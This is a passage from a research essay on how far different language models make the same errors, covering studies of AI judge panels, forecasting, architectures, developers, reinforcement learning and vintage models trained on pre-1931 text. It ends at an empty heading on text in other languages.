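Models also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. To compare the answers' meanings, they used a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers. By this measure, answers from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o began their descriptions of a line of iPhone cases with the same sales wording, and most models called time a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

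In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these percentages lack a suitable baseline. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the 80% mark that Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of repetition. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found more variety in the time metaphors than the original paper described. But when they repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the answers still used the river metaphor.

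Neither team asked people for metaphors, and people may well choose the river too. Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared language models with people on other creative tasks and found that the models' answers were much more alike than people's.

This is good evidence that asking several models for ideas yields fewer distinct ideas than one might hope. It is weak evidence about whether their errors are correlated, because comparing time to a river is not an error, and models that use the same metaphors can still get different dates wrong.

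### Nine judges

Kohli directly measured the errors of a panel of AI judges, the kind developers use to grade other models. The nine judges came from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of Llama 4, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, they read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as correct. Each of the three datasets supplied 1,000 items, chosen so that people had largely agreed on a third and disagreed somewhat or strongly on the rest.

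In the first dataset, the judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6. The nine judges were worth 2.35 and 2.48 independent ones in the other two datasets, and 1.99 in a separate test where they chose the better of two chatbot replies. Rewording the instructions or adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

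All nine judges were right on 290 of the first 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If the judges had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that if the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two datasets, the vote did worse than the best judge, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Someone choosing a judge in advance wouldn't know which was best, so a vote still protects against a poor choice, but it adds little accuracy beyond that. Weighting the votes by each judge's known accuracy barely helped, and the best of the reliable methods Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of what the panel had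 lost to correlation.

Kohli estimates that a panel of people doing the same task would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favours people in two ways. First, Kohli had no record of particular people's errors across items, so simulated panels by drawing ten labels per item from the pool of a hundred. This removes any tendency of two particular people to err together. Second, the correct label was defined as the one most people chose, so a mistake that most people made would count as correct, and models that avoided it would be marked wrong. The models' figure of about two depends on the human labels but not on the simulation.

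### Forecasts and estimates

Independence also matters when people average several models' forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, so Spiro could calculate each model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro concludes that the models amount to one forecaster with some noise, and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research.

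These are older models, and they may have read about some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models answered them correctly and with near certainty. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) also suggests that leaked questions don't inflate the correlation. Among four Claude and two Qwen models, the correlation of squared errors was 0.42 for events before the models' training data ended and 0.62 for later events.

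A more serious difficulty is that chance affects the outcome, which changes every forecaster's error at once. Two people who both say 50% before each toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors by Spiro's measure, though neither has made a mistake. Or suppose half of a set of events happen, and two forecasters each give an average of 60% to those that happen and 40% to those that don't. Each one's forecasts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 points, independently of the other's. Their errors would correlate at 0.8, even though their forecasts are independent given the outcome. Their accuracy would also be close to that of Spiro's models. A correlation of 0.77 therefore isn't enough by itself to establish that the models share misconceptions. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points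 on average.

With errors this correlated, a plain average gains little. Averaging three forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.77 removes about 15% of the error variance, and averaging any number removes at most 23%. Averaging three uncorrelated forecasts would remove 67%. Adding more models to the average also doesn't remove a lean towards "yes" that they all share.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, avoid the problem of chance by using Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that already has a definite value, such as how many litres of water a city drinks in a day. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 fairly small open models and measured errors in powers of ten. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between two answers from different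 models. By Kish's formula, thirty answers with a correlation of 0.59 are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its typical error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other at a few million. This pattern explained only about a sixth of the variance in the error shared by all of a model's answers to a question. When copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own, their estimates moved 93% closer together but became hardly any more accurate. Someone who saw only the final answers would have taken this for a strong consensus.

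Fortuna and Bertalanič say they can't tell from their data why different models err together. The models were also small, and most of their answers were wrong by more than a factor of three, so the results may not apply to the best current models.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared more recent models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. The researchers work for Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems. They gave each model the same news research. The forecasts of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were close together, and Grok 4's were further away. In the best team of five forecasts, removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7. On this evidence, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable, but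 Grok 4 was more distinct. The researchers chose the best team using the same 113 questions they scored it on, so the exact numbers could easily change.

Some averages of AI forecasts have been accurate, but that doesn't make the models independent, since a few well-informed sources can match a large crowd. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an experiment that found no detectable difference in accuracy between the median of 12 models and a crowd of 925 people, though on only 31 questions.

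The number of models matters most when their average is treated as an opinion poll. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses 241 models' estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the 241 models would count as about 2.5 independent opinions. Nobody knows the correlation for this question, but the models may well be repeating the same published surveys and essays. The analysis accounts for similarity among models from the same developer, but not for training text that models from all developers share.

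### Measurements on newer models

Most of the studies above used models from 2025 or earlier. Chen tested newer ones in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, alongside many smaller models.

| Test | Models | Questions | Mean error correlation | Share that every model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 0.53 | 5.2% |
| Contest programming | 18 | 63 | 0.27 | 7.9% |
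| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0.25 | 0% |

Kish's formula converts the correlations into limits of about 1.9, 3.7 and 4 independent models. By this measure, the models count as only a few sources, and the number varies by subject.

Programming had a much lower correlation than mathematics but at least as much joint failure (last column), although that figure rests on only five problems. The science result owed much to the multiple-choice format, because when dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one will usually pick the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and had the models write their own answers, there were 10 that no model got right. People usually ask chatbots questions without options, so multiple-choice tests probably make joint failure look rarer than it is in ordinary use.

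Shared errors were also common in other recent tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found, in an exploratory check that included three Claude models, that a model's confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would explain.

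Agreement between models can also be unreliable when their errors are only modestly correlated. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and found that errors in the models' stated verdicts had an average correlation of only 0.25. Yet up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, largely because the individual models were often wrong.

### The objection from hard questions

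All these figures might arise without any shared source. Suppose two models trained on entirely separate text take a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each model misses 1% of the easy questions and 59% of the hard ones, and within each half their mistakes are independent. Each model is then wrong 30% of the time overall, and the two models' errors correlate at 0.40. Kohli found about the same correlation among judges with about the same error rate.

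Tempting wrong answers could also explain why models choose the same wrong option. People who don't know that Canberra is the capital of Australia tend to say Sydney, wherever they went to school. The chance figure of one third on Helm holds only if all wrong options are equally attractive, but test writers try to make at least one plausible.

Mistakes in the answer key could produce the trend toward more correlated errors among more accurate models. Two perfect models would be marked wrong only on questions where the key is wrong, and they would always agree on those questions, so their error correlation would be 1. As models improve, these questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

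Kohli and Goel and colleagues both checked for difficulty and concluded that it explains little, but their checks depend on how well they measured which questions are hard for a model. Even if the objection is right, models that all fail on the same hard questions provide only weak evidence when they agree on a hard question. The cause does affect the remedy, because a model trained on different text would help if the errors came from shared text, but not if they came from the questions.

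## How much different architectures, developers and training methods add

A second model can be useful even if its errors correlate with the first model's. The strongest case for using several models is that their errors correlate less than those in one model's repeated answers. In tests by Chen, errors in repeated answers from one model correlated at 0.80, while errors of six different models with similar accuracy correlated at 0.42. By Kish's formula, three answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.15 independent answers, and one answer from each of three different models is equivalent to about 1.6.

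Models trained on the same text should still be somewhat independent, because a language model doesn't retain everything it processes. If a bridge's opening date appears only twice in the training text, whether a model can recall it may depend on the model's size, its random starting weights and how late in training the date appeared. Two models built differently will each miss some rare facts that the other retains, so one can sometimes correct the other. Neither can correct a misprint that both learned. How much a second model helps therefore depends partly on which kind of error is more common.

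### Architecture

A transformer uses an operation called attention, which compares the current position with every earlier one and draws information from those that get the most weight. Mamba, a newer design, instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. Each new word updates the summary and controls how much of the old content is kept. RWKV also keeps a fixed-size summary, but the influence of older words fades at rates learned in training. A transformer can look up the exact wording of an earlier sentence, while Mamba and RWKV can use that wording only if the summary still contains it.

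Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained three architectures on the same text in the same order, using six random seeds for each (seeds set a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training). They compared the probabilities that the models gave to about 78,000 words in sentences that weren't in the training text. From training step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the logarithms of these probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, across architectures as well as seeds.

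This result is weaker than it may seem. The models were tiny, with 130 to 169 million weights, and by step 80 they had processed only about 42 million tokens, far too few to learn many facts. Michaelov and colleagues also found that three simple properties of a word could explain up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions: how common it is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Any program that has learned these regularities will give "the" a high probability and "thermometer" a low one. A correlation of 0.93 also leaves about 14% of the variance unshared, which is easily enough for two models to give different dates for the same bridge.

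Architecture affects how often models make at least one kind of mistake. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, compared five pairs of models, each with one transformer and one Mamba model of matching size trained on the same data. They planted a false statement about a fact in the models' input and checked whether the models repeated it. In every pair with at least 410 million weights, the transformer did so more often. In the largest pair, the transformer repeated the falsehood on 650 of 666 items and Mamba on 566. Mamba could pick up planted facts that it didn't already know, so it hadn't simply failed to read the statements. But these totals mean that both models repeated the falsehood on at least 550 of the same items (83%), so using one to check the other would have missed most of these mistakes.

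Models with different architectures may also work similarly inside. *NinaXander* (2026) cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who broke the representations of a transformer and a Mamba model into simpler features and found that most features had a close match in the other model. They also found that the two models use similar mechanisms to continue a repeated pattern in text.

A bigger change is to stop writing from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from a blank full-length draft and refines every position in parallel over a few rounds (*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, 2026). Vicentino (2026) trained one small model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories and had each write 1,000 samples (*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*). In the left-to-right model's output, 3.3% of samples had a five-word opening that no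 other sample shared, compared with 93.4% in the diffusion model's. Nearly all the left-to-right samples started with "Once", while the diffusion model often began in the middle of a scene.

The models differed much less on other measures. Of all the two-word sequences in the samples, 27.5% were distinct for the left-to-right model and 29.7% for the diffusion model. Vicentino trained each model only once, and used a penalty on repetition when sampling from the diffusion model. Variety among one model's stories also doesn't measure independence between models, because a diffusion model could open every story differently and still make the same false claims as a left-to-right model.

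Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured how much each layer of three larger models changed the representation of the text it received from the previous layer. The models were Qwen2.5, which writes from left to right; LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch; and Dream, a diffusion model whose training began from Qwen2.5's weights. LLaDA's first 13 layers changed the representation very little, while Qwen2.5 had no such run of layers. LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems after six layers were removed, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42% after losing four.

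Dream's layers behaved much like Qwen2.5's, even after diffusion training. As a second opinion on Qwen2.5's answers, Dream therefore counts as a member of the same lineage, even though it generates text differently. LLaDA is a better candidate, but its developer and training data also differ from Qwen2.5's, so diffusion may not explain all of the contrast. Neither Vicentino nor the study of LLaDA and Dream measured whether diffusion models miss the same questions as other models, which a user would most need to know.

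### Degrees of kinship

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compared 67 open models, some more closely related than others. A transformer has many attention units, called heads. For each token in a document, the researchers added up the attention it received from all heads and all later positions, giving more weight where a head passed on a stronger signal. These totals form a profile of the document, with the highest values at the words the model draws on most. The researchers removed the effect of a word's position, then calculated the rank correlation between two models' profiles of the same document and averaged it over 850 documents.

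| What the two models have in common | Pairs | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One is the post-trained version of the other | 12 | 0.97 |
| One is a vision model built from the other | 3 | 0.94 |
| Same family, different sizes | 22 | 0.89 |
| Same design, size and data, different random seed | 225 | 0.82 |
| Same architecture, different labs | 28 | 0.79 |
| Different labs, data and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) | 85 | 0.76 |

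Profiles of two different documents agreed at only about 0.01, so the figures don't come from a general tendency such as attending to the start of a text. Agreement is only slightly lower between less closely related models. The 0.82 for different seeds is probably too low for models of ordinary size, because many of those pairs were very small models. Ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their seed agreed at 0.90. With 0.90 as the baseline, changing the lab, data and tokenizer lowers agreement by about 0.14 more than changing the seed alone.

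Maiorca and colleagues attribute the agreement to what the models learned to predict. They prove that, under assumptions about smoothness and how the influence of earlier words fades, two models with nearly the same next-word predictions must also be influenced by nearly the same words. Attention profiles approximately measure that influence. In one training run, a model's agreement with others stayed near zero until it predicted text better than word-pair statistics could. Mamba models have no attention, so the researchers measured which words influenced their predictions. Their pattern of influence correlated with the shared attention profile at 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for a transformer measured the same way.

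The profile records which words a model uses, but not what it concludes from them. Two models can both attend to "bridge" and "opened" in a question, yet one answers 1931 and the other 1937. Post-training can greatly change a model's answers, but it changes the profile less than a new random seed does. Maiorca and colleagues caution that the agreement doesn't imply that models converge in meaning.

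The same study, however, also compared how models divide attention among their heads, from the first layers to the last. On this measure, models with different architectures agreed at only 0.37, while a model and its post-trained or vision version agreed at 0.99. Models can therefore draw on the same words through quite differently organized networks, so their internal workings are partly independent. Finding out whether their errors are independent too would require testing them on questions with known answers.

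### Different developers

Chen found that using models from different companies adds only a little independence. Among 15 recent models, errors on a mixture of standard tests correlated at 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder multiple-choice test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. If every pair were correlated at these levels, a large group of models from different companies would be worth at most 2.2 independent models on the mixture and 2.6 on the harder test, compared with 1.9 and 2.5 for a group from one company. Kim and colleagues' leaderboard study also found that a shared company explains only a little of the overlap in wrong answers.

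*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared models from four developers on the same questions about 300 writing systems. The models' departures from the expected false-positive rates had an average correlation of 0.91. This figure is for error rates on groups of questions, which tend to correlate more strongly than errors on single questions because grouping averages out chance. Still, it suggests that these models have much the same biases about writing systems, despite their different developers.

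Gorbett and colleagues used 15 models from five families to test whether checking one model with another works better when the two come from different families. They used probes, simple classifiers that use a model's representation of a claim to predict whether the claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average representations of true and false claims, and a logistic probe uses logistic regression to fit a boundary between the two groups.

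| Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing model families lowered the error correlation for both kinds of probe but hardly changed false agreement. The small rise in false agreement with logistic probes could easily be chance.

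The formula for false agreement shows why the benefit is small. Suppose two probes each accept 20% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Changing the model family lowers the correlation to 0.26, which reduces false agreement to 8.2%. A modest gain in accuracy, with each probe accepting 17% of false claims and the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it about as much, to 8.0%.

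Differences in accuracy also affected the study's comparison of same-family and cross-family pairs. Two of the five families contained only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, pairing models from different families lowered false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and left it at 8.4% with logistic probes. When they also compared only models of similar size, they could no longer distinguish the drop in error correlation from chance, although few pairs remained.

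These results come from probes, and the models' written answers might show a different pattern. They are also averages, and false agreement for particular pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Someone with a set of labelled claims would do better to test candidate pairs directly than to choose them by company.

### What a mixed group can gain

Even when using models from different developers adds little independence on average, those models may still answer different questions correctly. Chen measured this by comparing the share of questions that the best single model answered correctly with the share that at least one model did. The difference is the largest improvement over the best model that choosing among the models' answers could achieve.

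| Test | Models | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of standard tests | 15 | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| Harder multiple-choice test | 15 | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Contest programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% |

On every test, other models correctly answered a good part of the questions the best model missed. This is evidence of partial independence, though the multiple-choice figures include lucky guesses. But it is hard to know which model to believe. Chen tried four routers, programs that choose a model for each question, on the mixture of standard tests. The most successful router captured about 9% of the possible gain, which could be due to chance. Another router, GPT-5-mini, was given a short description of each model's strengths and sent every question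 to the strongest model.

For each of the 455 possible trios of the 15 models, Chen compared the accuracy of the majority vote with that of the trio's best member. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate on the harder test and 2 points less accurate on the mixture, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. When the three models were about equally good, however, one answer from each beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average, and by 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen divided the samples. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2 points and could have been chance.

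Chen also measured how far pairwise correlations understate joint failure. A bell-curve model fitted to the correlations between all 67 models on the mathematics test predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.3% of questions, less than half the observed 5.2%. The observed share amounts to only 17 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. In random groups of models, the bell-curve prediction was accurate for pairs and became less accurate as the groups grew. Keeping only one model per company didn't remove the excess of joint failures over the prediction in the 15-model group.

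### Same meaning, different form

Models can seem more independent than they are because they write differently. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 answers to each of 279 open-ended requests from 18 models, most of them fairly small. They compared the answers on 25 measures, from overall meaning to the use of headings. For each measure, they calculated

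N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

The random distance is the average difference between answers chosen at random from all requests and models. N is 1 if answers from different models are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are as different as randomly chosen answers.

| What the measure compares | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning | 0.91 |
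| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Shared word sequences (a measure called BLEU) | 0.34 |
| Use of headings | 0.24 |
| How the answer opens | 0.12 |
| How the answer closes | 0.10 |

The models gave answers with similar meaning but different wording, and each had its own way of starting and finishing. If one answer is a bulleted list with a cheerful ending and another is two plain paragraphs, a reader may take them for separate opinions even though their content is nearly the same.

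The figure for overall meaning probably exaggerates the similarity. It comes from comparing whole answers, as the *Artificial Hivemind* study did. When Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers, this measure correlated with the ratings of meaning at only 0.42, while matching the answers sentence by sentence correlated at 0.61.

The trend over time also depends on the measure. The researchers compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. The distance between families fell by 10% on the whole-answer measure but rose by 9.6% on the sentence-level measure. Differences in the endings of answers more than doubled. Over the same period, repeated answers from one model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed clearly. Asking the same model again may therefore give less variety than it used to, which would make a second model relatively more useful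 for someone looking for ideas. The requests had no right answers, so the study could not measure whether the models' errors became more or less correlated.

### Reinforcement learning

Some people expect models to become less alike as developers use more reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The model learns from its own attempts, so an early preference affects what it tries next, whereas in pretraining its predictions don't change the text it learns from. If it happens to try algebra on geometry problems and succeeds, it will use algebra more and have fewer chances to discover that a drawing would have worked.

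A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model has two equally good methods, each starting with one unit of weight, and picks between them in proportion to their weights. Each time a method succeeds, it gains another unit. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. In the long run, the share of problems the model solves with the first method is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0% to 100%, and two copies that start out identical end up 33 percentage points apart on average. Real training is more complicated and often includes steps to preserve variety, but people at AI companies report that repeating training with a new random seed can change a model's personality.

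The same rewards can also make models more similar. Both copies in the example earn rewards only for correct answers, so their answers may become more alike even as their methods become more different. Different methods make their errors more independent only if the methods fail on different problems. Training on human ratings could also make different companies' models more similar, and Spiro suggests it as one reason those models make similar forecasting errors.

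Qiu and colleagues directly tested whether models diverge during post-training by following two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through three stages. After training on example answers, the distance in overall meaning between the two models' answers was 0.252. It fell to 0.172 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 0.164 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The answers also became more alike on sentence-level and word-overlap measures, but their headings, openings and closings grew more different.

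This test is limited because Ai2 built both models and may have post-trained them on similar data, which would bring them closer together. Most of the convergence came before reinforcement learning, which changed the distance by only 0.008. Karouzos and colleagues (2026), cited by Qiu and colleagues, found that the stage at which a model's answers lose variety depends on its training data and post-training methods. Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that less variety overall doesn't necessarily mean less variety among the good answers. Both studies concern variety within one model, which can shrink whether or not different models become more alike.

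Chen's results roughly suggest that reinforcement learning does not make models' errors much more independent. Developers use it heavily in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so a strong effect should produce a low error correlation there. Instead, the correlation was higher on mathematics than on programming or science. However, many of those models are small, and some questions may simply be hard for all of them.

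The largest models could still diverge more strongly. In its 2025 presentation of Grok 4, xAI showed about as much computing going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining, probably a far larger share than in Ai2's models. A fair test at that scale would be to train several copies of one pretrained model with different random seeds and compare which questions each gets wrong.

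## How much different training text adds

The comparisons so far changed a model's architecture, developer or post-training while leaving its training text much the same. If models err together because they share text, changing the text should reduce their shared errors more than changing any of these. Testing this requires pairs of models that differ in little besides their training text. Companies have little reason to build such pairs, so the evidence comes from research models, most of them small.

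### Dividing one corpus between two models

Li and colleagues trained pairs of very small language models on Shakespeare. They split the text into 80 equal blocks and varied how much of their training data the two models shared, from none to all. They then gave both models the same text and compared their representations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA measures how similar the representations of every pair of inputs are. It then scores how closely these similarities match between the two models, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

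The results roughly followed a straight line:

CKA = 0.80 + 0.07 × (share of examples in common)

Two models with no training examples in common scored about 0.80, and two with identical training text scored about 0.87. Sharing training text made about as little difference when the researchers tested the models on children's stories or Wikipedia articles instead. Pairs trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, scored about 0.97 however many stories they shared.

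Training text may still matter a lot, because even in the pairs with no text in common, both models learned from Shakespeare, with the same vocabulary, characters and verse. Separate web pages can also repeat the same content. Suppose ten web pages give the same wrong opening date for a bridge, and a researcher randomly assigns each page to one of two models. The models will have no pages in common, but there is a 99.8% chance that both will have trained on the wrong date.

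Li and colleagues also varied the kind of text. They trained each model on up to three collections, such as stories, computer code, textbooks and web pages, and changed how many collections the two models shared. On text from collections that neither model had trained on, the fitted CKA rose from 0.58 with no shared collections to 1.00 when all were shared. The levels probably aren't comparable with those in the Shakespeare experiment, where two models trained on identical text reached only 0.87. But the rise of 0.42 is six times the largest rise from sharing examples within Shakespeare, so two models trained on different kinds of writing are much less alike than two trained on different pages of the same kind.

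The training task also affects how similar two models are. In another experiment, two image classifiers trained on the same pictures, each showing a coloured shape and a digit. Their CKA was close to 0 when one learned to name the shape and the other the digit, but about 0.65 when both learned to name the shape, digit and colour. Since all language models learn the same task in pretraining, some similarity would probably remain even between models whose training texts had nothing in common.

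These experiments measured how similar the models' representations were, not whether the models made the same mistakes. The two models in every pair also had the same architecture. Li and colleagues caution that nobody has established how high a CKA score must be to count as strong similarity.

### A model from 1930 and its twin

Vintage language models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date, differ much more in their training text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, the largest they knew of. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings.

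They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a cleaned selection of pages from Common Crawl, using the same architecture and amount of computing. Apart from chance effects in training, any difference between the twins should come from their text.

| Test | talkie compared with its web-trained twin |
|---|---|
| Language understanding | Similar |
| Numeracy | Similar |
| Knowledge | Worse; leaving out questions that make no sense for 1930 roughly halves the gap |
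| Python programming | Far worse, but slowly improving as vintage models grow |

For the programming test, the researchers gave several pairs of vintage and web-trained models some example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

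The similar scores in language and numeracy show that very different texts can teach the same general skills, but the twins may still get different questions wrong.

Some of the remaining gap comes from how talkie's text was transcribed, not from its period. All of it was transcribed from paper, mostly by software that often garbles old print. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Garbled text probably makes talkie's mistakes less like its twin's, but only because it causes talkie to make more of them.

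### How modern text gets back in

Keeping later text out of a vintage corpus is difficult because libraries record some dates wrongly and old books often come with modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents whose phrases looked too recent, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights could still name the US president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version has picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

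*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such leaks are by asking the chat version of talkie about 1,025 events from after 1930. The model gave correct information about 0.9% of them, but never with the right year. Of 719 earlier events, it gave correct information about 53.3%, and both correct information and the right year for 34.5%. Leaked facts about major events therefore seem rare. Luo and colleagues warn that modern social values could also leak in and would be much harder to detect.

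Post-training brought in a more direct modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers to new prompts, and trained talkie towards the answers Claude preferred. During this training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this training, the 7-billion-weight version wrote its answers as lists, like a modern web article. Finally, the researchers trained talkie on conversations it had held with Claude Opus 4.6.

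The chat version of talkie learned to answer questions partly from Claude, so it shares some ancestry with Claude. The base version had only pretraining and doesn't share that ancestry, but it is much less useful for answering questions. In Luo and colleagues' test, it gave correct information and the right year for only 2.9% of the earlier events.

*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, also tested talkie's writing. It reported that talkie was only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade, and that no model fully avoided a style that language models share. Claude's ratings may be one reason in talkie's case. Another is that talkie's corpus covers a whole century, and nothing in its training required it to tell decades apart.

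### Other vintage models

Luo and colleagues built their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. Its corpus of 54 billion tokens is about a fifth the size of talkie's. They were stricter in post-training, where the answers TypewriterLM learned from could contain only words found in a particular passage from before the cutoff, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Even so, Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples, and a language model helped choose which examples to keep.

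TypewriterLM still had leaks, including the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to volumes in long-running series, which the library had dated by the year the series began.

Their most useful result on independence comes from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed scenes with modern topics, leaving activities such as cooking and fishing. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite many of the remaining scenes in 1800s style, so that "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

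| Model | Training text | Accuracy, modern wording | Accuracy, old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Modern | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie (base) | Up to 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1700–1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |

On the rewritten questions, the modern models did worse and TypewriterLM did better, while talkie's small gain could be chance. Qwen's lead over talkie shrank from 15 points to less than 2. If the rewriting had simply made the questions harder, every model should have done worse. Which questions are hard therefore depends partly on a model's training text, and models trained on different texts should make at least some different mistakes, though the accuracies don't show how many.

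Vintage models aren't necessarily independent of each other, either. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from Institutional Books, a collection of scanned books from Harvard's library, and Levine and colleagues drew on the same project for talkie. If a Harvard book gives a wrong date, both models may have learned the error.

Luo and colleagues also describe Ranke-4B, a family of vintage models that a team of economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens. The models have 4 billion weights each and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Comparing them could show how a few more years of text change a model. But the models with later cutoffs presumably trained on much of the same older text, so the family would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted several independent sources.

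### Text in another language

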